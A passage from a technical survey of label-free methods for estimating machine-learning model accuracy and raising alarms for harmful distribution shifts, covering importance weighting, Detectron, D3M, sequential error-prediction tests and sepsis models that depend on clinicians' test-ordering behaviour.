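*Importance weighting* relies directly on the assumption of covariate shift. Suppose 80% of the labelled source photographs were taken by day, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% at night, with an error rate of 30%, so the overall error rate is 10%. If 60% of the new photographs were taken at night, the operator weights each source night photograph by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each source day photograph by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

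With more than a few variables, nobody can calculate such ratios by hand, so a common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives a case a probability *p* of being new, its weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). A night photograph has *p* = 0.75, which again gives a weight of 3. Images have so many pixels that the ratios are hard to estimate. This may be why importance weighting did poorly in the comparison on 18 test sets, where its estimates were off by an average of 13.8 points.

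For tabular data such as loan records, matching selected statistics may be enough. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, divide every input, and also the model's prediction, into ten bins. They then reweight the old cases so that the share in each bin matches the new data. Many sets of weights can achieve this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights, which has the form

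$$\lambda_i = \frac{\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_j))}$$

where *Φ(x_i)* records the bins that case *i* falls into and *ξ* contains one adjustable number for each bin. Keeping the weights nearly equal prevents a handful of unusual old cases from dominating the estimate.

Matching averages alone would not be enough. For example, if half the old cases have the value −1 and half have +1, while half the new cases have −2 and half have +2, both averages are zero. But two models that differ only on values between 1.5 and 2.5 would never disagree on the old cases and would disagree on half of the new ones.

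They also prove that if the bins capture every way two candidate models can disagree, the estimate's error is at most the best single model's combined error on the reweighted old data and the new data. When no single model does well on both, this bound is useless, and they expect every reweighting method to fail.

Amoukou and colleagues created 292 shifts by splitting three tabular datasets on one input at a time. In this test, they counted a shift as harmful if it raised error at all. Their method detected 76.5% of harmful shifts and raised false alarms in 5.6% of harmless ones. A method using weights from a classifier detected almost as many harmful shifts (75.7%) but raised false alarms in 17.1% of harmless ones.

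The advantage was larger on census data from different US states and years. For shifts that raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points, their estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 for classifier weights. But every census shift was harmful, so this test could not reveal false alarms.

### Confidence combined with the spread of predictions

The 2022 methods now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones. After a shift, a model often puts too many images into a few classes. The road-scene model, for example, would report far too many lorries. Average confidence doesn't reveal this pattern, but several of the newer methods use it.

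Deng and colleagues measure confidence and spread together. They arrange the model's probabilities in a table *P* with *n* rows, one for each image, and *k* columns, one for each class, and calculate

$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}$$

The numerator is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values, which is large when each row puts most of its probability on one class and the rows differ from one another. With ten classes and many images, the score is 1 if the model gives one class a probability of 100% for every image and predicts each class equally often. If it gives the same class 100% for every image, the score falls to 0.32, although its average confidence is still 100%. If it gives every class 10% for every image, the score is 0.1.

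Researchers tested twelve scores for estimating accuracy on four groups of image data, including 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation images. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in accuracy across test sets was explained by a straight-line fit to each score. On average, the nuclear norm explained 98%, thresholding 89% and average confidence 86%. The gap between the nuclear norm and thresholding was widest for ConvNeXt, a modern network, on the corrupted ImageNet images, where they explained 97% and 41% respectively. Thresholding did slightly better than the nuclear norm on a set of corruptions that imitate depth and camera movement.

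These figures are not estimation errors. Converting a score of 0.7 into an accuracy requires first fitting the line on labelled test sets of varying difficulty. Deng and colleagues fitted their lines on artificially corrupted images and found that real-world test sets fell close to the same lines.

Naturally rare classes are a more serious problem for the nuclear norm. It became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence still tracked accuracy. A lender's data with a 3% default rate would fall far below that ratio.

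### Radar detectors and the expected share of each class

Zang and colleagues use the class shares in the labelled training data as a reference, instead of assuming that all classes are equally common. Their detectors decide whether a radar echo comes from a target or from clutter, such as reflections from the background. Clutter changes over time, and nobody can promptly verify what each echo was.

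Suppose half of the echoes in the training data came from targets, but the detector now labels 80% of echoes as targets, always with a confidence of 0.95. If half of the new echoes still come from targets, at least 30% (80% minus 50%) of the detector's answers must be wrong, but the error rate estimated from average confidence is 5%.

Zang and colleagues' method pairs each output with a label, keeping each class's share of the labels the same as in the training data and making the total mismatch as small as possible. In the example, 30% of the outputs get a label that contradicts them, with a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the other 70% get a matching label, with a mismatch of 0.05 each. The estimated error rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. Zang and colleagues prove that, if the class shares have not changed since training, the estimate is always at least half the gap between the detector's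 class shares and the true ones. A variant counts the pairs whose mismatch exceeds a threshold learned from labelled data, so that a few extreme outputs cannot dominate the result.

The correction depends on the class shares staying the same. If a fleet arrives and 80% of echoes really come from targets, the detector may be nearly perfect, but the estimated error rate is still 32%. A label shift therefore produces a false alarm, as a recession would for a credit model.

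Zang and colleagues tested the method on public radar measurements of objects such as a steel buoy and a passing cargo ship. Average confidence became less accurate as the gap between predicted and true shares grew. Both of their estimates were consistently more accurate than the label-free methods used for comparison. This kind of matching also did well on images. In the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, an earlier version was off by 7.7 points on average, or 6.7 with a threshold.

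### Separate corrections for each class in medical images

A single correction for overconfidence can also misestimate accuracy when some classes are rare. Suppose a skin-lesion model labels 900 of 1,000 validation images benign, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 95%. It labels the other 100 malignant, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60%. Overall, its confidence is 96.3% and its accuracy is 91.5%, so a single correction subtracts 4.8 points from its confidence.

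At a new hospital, the model labels half the images malignant. If its confidence and accuracy for each label stay the same, its average confidence is 93.5% and the corrected estimate is 88.7%, but its true accuracy is 77.5%. Subtracting 2 points from its confidence in each benign answer and 30 from its confidence in each malignant one, then averaging, gives the correct figure.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to several methods. For thresholding, they learn a separate threshold for each predicted class. They tested the methods on three classification tasks with 197 shifts, including skin-lesion images from seven other datasets. Separate thresholds reduced the average error in the accuracy estimates from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When they also rescaled the model's confidence before setting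 the thresholds, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points.

Accuracy can be misleading for a rare disease, so the researchers also estimated the F1-score, which combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model reports. Separate corrections reduced the estimates' average error from 21.3 to 14.0 points, still too large to detect a moderate decline. The results were much better for models that outline organs or lesions in scans, where the error fell from 12.9 to 4.7 points for heart scans and from 15.4 to 4.7 for three-dimensional scans of the brain and prostate.

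The method still estimated accuracy poorly when the mix of classes changed severely. When the new images came only from the two rarest of ten classes, separate corrections reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues intend the method for shifts in how scanners and hospitals acquire images. They advise that patient populations and class proportions should be similar and that labels should keep the same meaning. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

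### A reference built from an outside model

All the estimates so far, apart from those based on disagreement or reweighting, use only the outputs of the model under test. Li, Zhao and colleagues add a second opinion from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They use CLIP, a public model that matches images with text descriptions, and a similar model called SigLIP. Their method has four steps:

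1. Run both models on the new images.
2. Rescale the outside model's probabilities, which are nearly equal across classes, until they are as close as possible to those of the deployed model.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score how well the deployed model's probabilities match this average, and apply a threshold chosen on labelled source images as before.

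If both models give "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the outside model instead gives "dog" 90%, the average is 50% for each class and the score falls to 0.50. A confident mistake can therefore score below the threshold if the outside model doesn't share it.

With CLIP, the new method's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. The gains varied widely. The new method was off by only 2.1 points on the CIFAR-10 test set where thresholding was off by 12, but on MNIST it was off by 12.4 points, far worse than average confidence.

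A further test suggests that CLIP, the outside model, contributes less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced its outputs with random ones, the average error in estimated accuracy rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than thresholding alone. The information in CLIP's outputs therefore accounts for about 1.6 points of the improvement.

The choice of settings matters about as much. SigLIP had the lowest average estimation error of all, 5.7 points, when the scaling was fixed, but its error was 7.3 points with the scaling learned in step 2. An operator without labels cannot directly tell which combination is best for a new task, and Li, Zhao and colleagues leave the choice of outside model as an open question.

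### Data faults and population change at the same time

Inputs can also change because the software that prepares them has broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people are losing interest, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, which has no effect on whether they leave.

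As with other shifts that can't be distinguished from the inputs alone, the right estimate depends on which of these changes happened. The researchers simulated each change and estimated the model's F1-score in three ways. One, importance weighting, assumes that the population has changed. Another, optimal transport, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, and pairs each new record with an old labelled one. The table gives the average error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1.

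| What changed | Assuming no change in F1-score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was correct, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. Neither method was useful when both changes occurred together.

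Leest and colleagues resolve the ambiguity using the software's records, which can show, for example, how often a match failed or how old a stored figure was. They introduce the same fault into old labelled data at the same rate, then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault did not affect. Because the labels are known, they can run the model on the reweighted data and calculate its performance directly.

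Rerunning the test with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would change the estimated F1-score. If the estimate is 0.60 with all current faults and 0.70 without the failed match, fixing the match should raise the score by 0.10. An operator with several broken inputs can compare these gains to decide which to repair first.

The method was tested on twelve public tabular datasets and three dated ones about subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. Treating the two sources of change separately generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from repairs. But the faults were artificial, and in the main experiments the method was given full information about which fault had occurred. It also cannot reproduce a concept shift, such as subscribers starting to leave for a new reason.

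### The assumption behind each estimate

An operator can choose among these signals by asking which assumption is most plausible for the shifts that the model is likely to meet.

| Signal | Assumption it needs | Example of a shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence equals the chance of being right | Snow that the model confidently mistakes for a lorry |
| Share above a confidence threshold | Confidence and correctness stay related as in the source data | Errors that appear only among confident answers |
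| Disagreement between two models | The models share about half their errors | A new kind of image that misleads both in the same way |
| Agreement line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Heavy noise, or tissue slides from a new source |
| Confidence combined with spread | The classes are about equally common | A sharp rise in one class |
| Matching to training class shares | Class shares have not changed | A recession that doubles defaults |
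| Separate correction for each class | Confidence and correctness stay related within each predicted class | A different patient population |
| Outside foundation model | The outside model doesn't share the deployed model's errors | Images that are unfamiliar to both models |
| Importance weighting and moment matching | The relation between input and label is unchanged, and old cases resemble the new ones | A new law that makes it easier to avoid repaying a debt |
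| Reproducing recorded data faults | The records reveal every important fault, and the relation between true inputs and label is unchanged | A fault that no record shows |

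## Hospital alarms from model disagreement and predicted error

Someone still has to decide whether to act on an estimate of a model's accuracy. With an alarm, a hospital makes that decision in advance by setting a rule, and staff investigate the model only when a batch of new patients breaks it. The alarm should go off for harmful shifts but not harmless ones, however much the patients have changed.

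Researchers judge an alarm that predicts model failure by its *detection rate*, the share of harmful shifts that set it off, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that do. The operator limits the false-alarm rate, usually to 5% or 10%, but that limit often covers only batches from the old population. False alarms are harder to avoid when the population has changed harmlessly.

### Why changed inputs are a poor trigger

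The simplest alarm tests whether the new inputs still follow the old distribution. But a large change in the inputs can be harmless, as with the lender's northern and southern applicants, and the more data the test has, the more often it detects harmless changes. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients who arrive by ambulance rises from 40% to 43%, and the hospital's model is equally accurate whether or not patients arrive by ambulance. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level detects the rise, and so raises a false alarm, in about 22% of batches of 200 patients and more than 99% of batches of 5,000.

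### Detectron's search for disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, a method that trains new models to disagree with the deployed one. The accuracy estimates discussed earlier instead count how often two independently trained models happen to disagree.

For each new batch, Detectron trains a classifier of the same type as the deployed model. The classifier must give the correct labels on the training data and also contradict the deployed model on the new batch. If the new patients resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, because contradicting the model about a new patient means getting similar old patients wrong. If the new patients are unlike any in the training data, the classifier is free to disagree. The loss that it minimises is

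$$L = \frac{1}{|P|+|Q|}\left(\sum_{x \in P} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x \in Q} \tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x))\right)$$

where *f* is the deployed model, *g* the new classifier, *P* the training data and *Q* the new batch. The first loss is the usual one for classification. The second is low when *g* gives little probability to the answer of *f*.

The weight *λ* is 1/(|*Q*| + 1). With a batch of 20 patients, contradicting the model on all 20 counts for 20/21, less than getting one more training case right, so accuracy on the training data always takes priority. An earlier theoretical algorithm enforced the same priority by making as many copies of the training data as there were training cases, which would turn 10,000 records into 100 million.

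Detectron then trains more classifiers on the patients for whom every classifier so far has matched the deployed model's prediction. The final disagreement rate is the share of patients in the batch for whom at least one classifier's prediction differs from the deployed model's. Detectron raises the alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rate on held-out old data.

The method is awkward for a hospital, which must keep its training records available to the monitor and train new models for every batch.

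### How D3M works

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both requirements with a method called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. The hospital does all the training before deployment:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
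2. Draw a batch of old patients whom the network did not see in training. Their labels are not needed.
3. For each patient, draw a set of scores, convert it into probabilities and pick a class at random according to those probabilities. The picks for the whole batch form one alternative set of predictions. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Calculate how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed model, and keep the highest rate.
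5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 batches. The 1,000 highest rates form the reference distribution. With a 5% false-alarm limit, the threshold is the rate that only 5% of them exceed.

Once the model is in use, the monitor applies steps 3 and 4 to each new batch of the same size. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate reaches the threshold. The deployed model's own predictions don't change.

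The random picks in step 3 are essential. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used the most probable class from each draw, the highest disagreement rate was about 5% for both old and harmful batches, because the alternatives differed only in the last layer. With random picks, the rates on old data were about 30% to 50%, and harmful batches often scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

But the random picks also change what D3M measures. It draws each patient's answer independently instead of applying one rule to every patient, as a rival model would. The expected disagreement rate is therefore one minus the average probability of drawing the deployed model's answer. This makes D3M closer in practice to average confidence than to Detectron, and it is likely to miss confident mistakes for the same reason average confidence does.

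### What the guarantees assume

D3M's theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised version that searches all models with low error on the old data for the one that disagrees most. They assume that the inputs determine a yes-or-no outcome through a noise-free rule, and that this rule stays the same after the shift, which excludes concept shift. Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen limit by at most a small amount that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow.

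However, the theorem counts a shift as harmless only if no model that is accurate on the old data disagrees with the deployed model more on the new data than on the old. A shift can fail to meet this definition without raising the deployed model's error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* gives an example in which the deployed model is always right but the alarm still goes off. The new cases fall in a region with no old data, so another model can match the old labels and still disagree with the deployed model there.

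Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. Disagreement must rise by at least 2*κ* plus a margin, where *κ* is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, and disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than *κ*. No shift can therefore meet the condition, and the theory doesn't rule out false alarms of this kind.

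D3M can also miss a harmful shift. If accurate models can disagree more on the old data than on the new data, the detection rate falls to roughly the false-alarm limit, no matter how large the batch is. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model to make this less likely.

The practical version of D3M also departs from the ideal one. For heart disease, the alternative models that disagreed most were right on only 65% of the training data, while the deployed model was right on 76% of held-out data. Nguyen and colleagues compare D3M to a miscalibrated balance, which can still be useful because the same bias affects old and new batches. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on experiments and isn't covered by the theorems.

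### Three benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three harmful shifts. They trained a heart-disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and monitored it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, where its accuracy was 11 points lower. They also monitored a model that classified small photographs on a newly collected test set (CIFAR-10.1), where its accuracy was 13 points lower, and a model that classified tissue slides on slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), where its accuracy was 5 points lower.

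The next table gives detection rates by batch size with a 10% false-alarm limit. The input test trains a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones.

| Task | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| Heart disease | Input test | 15% | 51% | 98% | – | – |
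| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Photographs | Input test | 3% | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |
| Tissue slides | Input test | 11% | 59% | 59% | – | – |

Detectron usually did slightly better than D3M on small batches. D3M's results for heart disease also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases. D3M's main advantage is that it needs less computation. For the tissue slides, preparing its reference distribution took less than a tenth of the computation Detectron needed.

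These detection rates are optimistic for D3M. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shift, which a hospital can't do before the shift happens. For the photographs, raising just one setting, the *temperature*, from 2 to 10 cut detection from almost 100% to 34%. A higher temperature makes the probabilities in step 3 more even. They also repeated the experiment until ten runs had a false-alarm rate below 10% on unseen old data, and reported only those runs. A hospital could check the false-alarm rate in the same way, because this needs only old data, but it would have to discard any monitor that failed.

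All three shifts were harmful, so these tests reveal nothing about false alarms under harmless shifts.

### More than 200,000 hospital patients

Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals in GEMINI, a Canadian database of general-medicine patients. The model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 features, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours.

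In the first experiment, the model was trained on patients admitted up to mid-2017 and monitored in half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. Patients' characteristics, tests and treatments changed over this time, especially during the pandemic, but the model's performance hardly fell, so every alarm was false. With a 5% limit, D3M's false-alarm rate stayed low, while two methods that measure how far the data have moved raised noticeably more. The paper presents these rates in charts, without exact figures.

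In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days. They then increased the share of patients over 85 in the test group to 100%. Of these older patients, 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly when their share was large, and D3M detected the change. All the other methods did too, including those that had raised too many alarms in response to harmless drift over time, so this experiment doesn't show that D3M is better at finding harm. D3M's results on that harmless drift are stronger evidence for it, although they come from one model in one group of hospitals.

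The monitor used batches of 200 patients. At 2018 admission rates, all seven hospitals together would fill a batch in about two days, and an average hospital alone would take about two weeks.

### Tracking predicted errors

D3M's false-alarm limit applies to each batch separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every check. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas limits that chance across all checks, but it requires the true outcomes.

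Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues extended that test to unlabelled data in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. The obvious approach is to put the average predicted error in place of the average true error. But predicted errors were often inaccurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in true errors. The researchers therefore ask less of the predictor, which only has to separate large errors from small ones:

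1. Train the error predictor on labelled cases that the deployed model did not learn from.
2. On other labelled cases, choose one cut-off for true errors and another for predicted errors. Cases with a predicted error above the second cut-off count as flagged. At most 20% of flagged cases may have a small true error, and within that limit the flags should catch as many large errors as possible.
3. Run the error predictor on every new case and record the share it flags.
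4. Subtract the share of old cases that the predictor flagged wrongly, and then a margin for statistical uncertainty. The result is a lower limit on the share of large errors.
5. Raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the old data by more than the tolerance.

Step 4 relies on the inequality

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(E>q) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(S=1) - P_0(S=1,\,E \leq q)$$

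where *E* is the true error, *q* its cut-off, *S* = 1 means that the predictor flags the case, *P₀* is the old distribution and *P_k* the distribution of the *k*th new case. The inequality holds if wrong flags are no more common among the new cases than among the old ones. Nobody can check this without labels. In the experiments of Amoukou and colleagues, it was true only about half the time, although the excess was often below one percentage point when it was false.

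The margin comes from a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% confidence limit is reliable for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A confidence sequence uses wider margins, so that there is a 95% probability that all its limits are correct, however often the hospital checks. The margins still shrink as the hospital observes more patients.

The upper limit in step 5 can apply to either all large errors in the old data or only those the predictor flagged. The researchers mainly used the second limit because it detects far more shifts, but its guarantee is narrower, since flagged errors can rise while unflagged ones fall.

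This test and the original one by Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model errs on 10% of its first 9,000 patients and 14% of later ones, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Even with every label available, the running average passes 11% only after another 3,000 patients. A hospital could restart the average every few months, but each restart creates another chance of a false alarm.

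### Shifts across states and years

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2014 to 2018. For each state and Puerto Rico, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to the other 50 places in each of the five years, with the shift starting at the 3,300th case. They counted any rise in error as harmful.

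| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false | Average case at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% | 3,727 |
| Average predicted error | 1% | 19% | 4,945 |

The 1.9% is a share of all alarms, not a false-alarm rate, so it also depends on how many of the shifts were harmful. The method missed about half the harmful shifts, though some of these may have raised the error only slightly.

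Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health-survey data. In 1,700 batches of 1,000 cases with no shift, Detectron raised an alarm on 1,493 batches and their method on none. In larger batches, some of which contained harmful shifts, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 40% to 74%, and at most 4% of its alarms were false.

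The comparison may be unfair to Detectron. A test with a 5% or 10% limit on false alarms should rarely go off when nothing has changed, so a rate of 88% suggests that Detectron was miscalibrated for this experiment, not just that disagreement is a weak signal.

### What newer methods change

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimising Detectron's loss can fail to produce the greatest possible disagreement. For example, suppose a type of image counts three times as much in the new data as in the old, after weighting. A classifier that maximised disagreement would contradict the deployed model on those images. But with ten classes, the loss spreads the disagreement over the other nine. When the loss is minimised, the classifier gives the deployed model's answer a probability of 25% and each other class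 about 8%, so it still agrees with the deployed model.

With two classes, the other class gets 75%, so this problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as death. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that provably avoids the flaw, and in their tests, using it detected more of the harmful shifts.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to pre-trained models for tables, which take labelled examples as input instead of learning new weights for each task. Their method briefly adjusts the model's final part to contradict its own answers on the new batch while fitting a small set of labelled old cases, then measures the error on those old cases. On a familiar batch the two goals conflict, so the error stays high. An unusually low error therefore sets off the alarm.

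Across 14 datasets, this method matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. With a 5% limit and 99 reference batches, its false-alarm rate is provably at most 6%, but only if the inputs have not changed at all. The researchers acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't apply to their main results, because they used known shifts to choose a setting for them.

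*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a sequential test that keeps updating its estimate of how the data are changing. It limits the average frequency of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. On three datasets, including one from software that writes clinical notes, such monitors detected shifts sooner than fixed ones with the same level of false alarms. They detect changes whether or not they are harmful, so an alarm still needs investigating. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds a few true labels to the predicted ones, so it doesn't have to assume how accurate the predictions are.

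### One batch through both monitors

An invented example shows how the two designs differ. A hospital's model predicts which patients will need intensive care, and it was wrong for 10% of past patients. A new batch contains 140 patients similar to past ones and 60 patients over 85, who were rare before. The model is wrong for 14 patients in the first group and 18 in the second, so its error rate on the batch is 16%, but the hospital doesn't know this yet.

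With D3M, each draw has an 80% chance of matching the model's own answer for familiar patients and a 65% chance for the older ones. The average disagreement rate is therefore 20% on old batches and 24.5% on the new one. The highest disagreement rate among 5,000 alternatives is typically about 31% on old batches, and it exceeds 33% in only 5% of old batches. On the new batch it is about 36%, which is above 33%, so the alarm goes off.

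The error predictor flagged 8% of past patients, made up of 6.5% for whom the model was wrong and 1.5% for whom it was right. In the new batch, it flags 11 of the familiar patients and 15 of the older ones, or 13% of the total. Subtracting the 1.5% leaves 11.5%. Adding a tolerance of one point to the 6.5% gives an alarm threshold of 7.5%, if there are enough past records to ignore their uncertainty. If the margin is 7 points after 200 patients, the lower limit is 4.5% and there is no alarm. If the same mix of patients continues and the margin falls to 3 points after 1,000 patients, the lower limit is 8.5% and the alarm goes off.

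D3M is faster here, while the sequential test limits false alarms across all the checks the hospital will make. But if the model had been wrong about only 6 of the 60 older patients, its error rate would still be 10%, and both methods would raise false alarms because the inputs and predictions would be the same.

### Shared mistakes and changed outcomes

Disagreement can't reveal a failure when every plausible model makes the same mistake. Suppose a laboratory installs a machine that reports potassium levels too low, so patients with dangerous levels look like the healthy patients in the old records. Any model that is accurate on the old records will predict that these patients are safe. Detectron can't train a classifier to disagree with that prediction without also getting the old patients wrong. D3M's sampled models will also mostly agree with the deployed model, because the deployed model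 is confident about patients who look healthy. The sampled models differ only in the network's last layer, so none of them can detect a difference between patients that the earlier layers don't capture.

An error predictor has a similar weakness because it learns from old mistakes. Suppose a new virus makes some young patients with mild symptoms deteriorate quickly. In the old records, the model was nearly always right about such patients, so the error predictor doesn't flag them. If the patients look the same on paper as before, it still flags 8% of them even if the model's error rate has doubled to 20%. D3M's disagreement rate would not change either. (Treatment can also alter the outcomes themselves, a particular problem for sepsis alerts.)

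Checking predictions against true outcomes would reveal both failures, and some outcomes are known quickly. If a model predicts death within 14 days, an average GEMINI hospital would learn the outcomes of one batch of 200 patients in about the time it takes to admit the next 200. If the error rate had doubled from 10% to 20%, that batch would contain about 40 wrong predictions instead of 20.

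## Sepsis models and signals that depend on clinicians

Many entries in a hospital record exist only because a doctor or nurse decided to measure something, and that decision alone can reveal how ill the patient is. A model that uses these entries depends on staff behavior as well as patients' health, and either can change without the other. If staff treat the patients the model flags, they may also change the outcomes the hospital later uses to check it. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have both problems.

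### The hour of a blood test

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well laboratory tests predict patient survival rather than model failure. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005, and checked whether each patient was still alive three years after that year ended.

They first tested whether merely having a test on record predicted survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It did for 233 of 272 common tests (86%). Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

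They then compared how accurately each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. Timing was the more accurate predictor for 118 of 174 tests (68%). The difference can be large, as it was for the white blood cell count, which is often abnormal during an infection.

| White-cell test | Three-year survival |
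|---|---|
| Normal result, 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low result, 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High result, 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal result, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low result, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High result, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely see healthy patients at 4 am, so a test at that hour can be a sign of illness even though the test itself is harmless. Early-morning tests are also more common among patients staying in hospital, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the pattern. Their models were deliberately simple and each used one type of test, so timing might add less to a model that already has a patient's full record.

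The number of entries is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,000 patients who received anaesthetics, severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on about seven times as many.

### What a new ordering rule does

A doctor who orders a test has usually noticed something that the record doesn't contain, such as confusion or grey skin. The order is therefore a proxy for what the doctor noticed, but only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

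Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department, and doctors order a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, for the 100 who worry them. Of these, 30 have sepsis, compared with 10 of the other 900. A model trained on these records learns to associate an order with a 30% chance of sepsis and no order with a chance of about 1%.

The hospital then adopts a rule that everyone with a fever gets the test. This adds 400 patients, of whom 5 have sepsis, so 35 of the 500 patients with an order now have sepsis, or 7%. The model still uses the old rate of 30%, so on another 1,000 similar patients it predicts about 156 cases of sepsis when there are 40.

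As with the lender's late phone bills, nobody could tell from the inputs alone that the model had failed. An epidemic that gave doctors five times as many patients to worry about would also raise the share of patients with an order from 10% to 50%, and in that case the model might be right.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, and its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so an alert that relies on the prescription may come too late to help. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

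The best-known of those results comes from Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

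At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 183 of the flagged stays, the patient had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time, so the model flagged 38 stays for each case in which it might have improved on what the doctors did.

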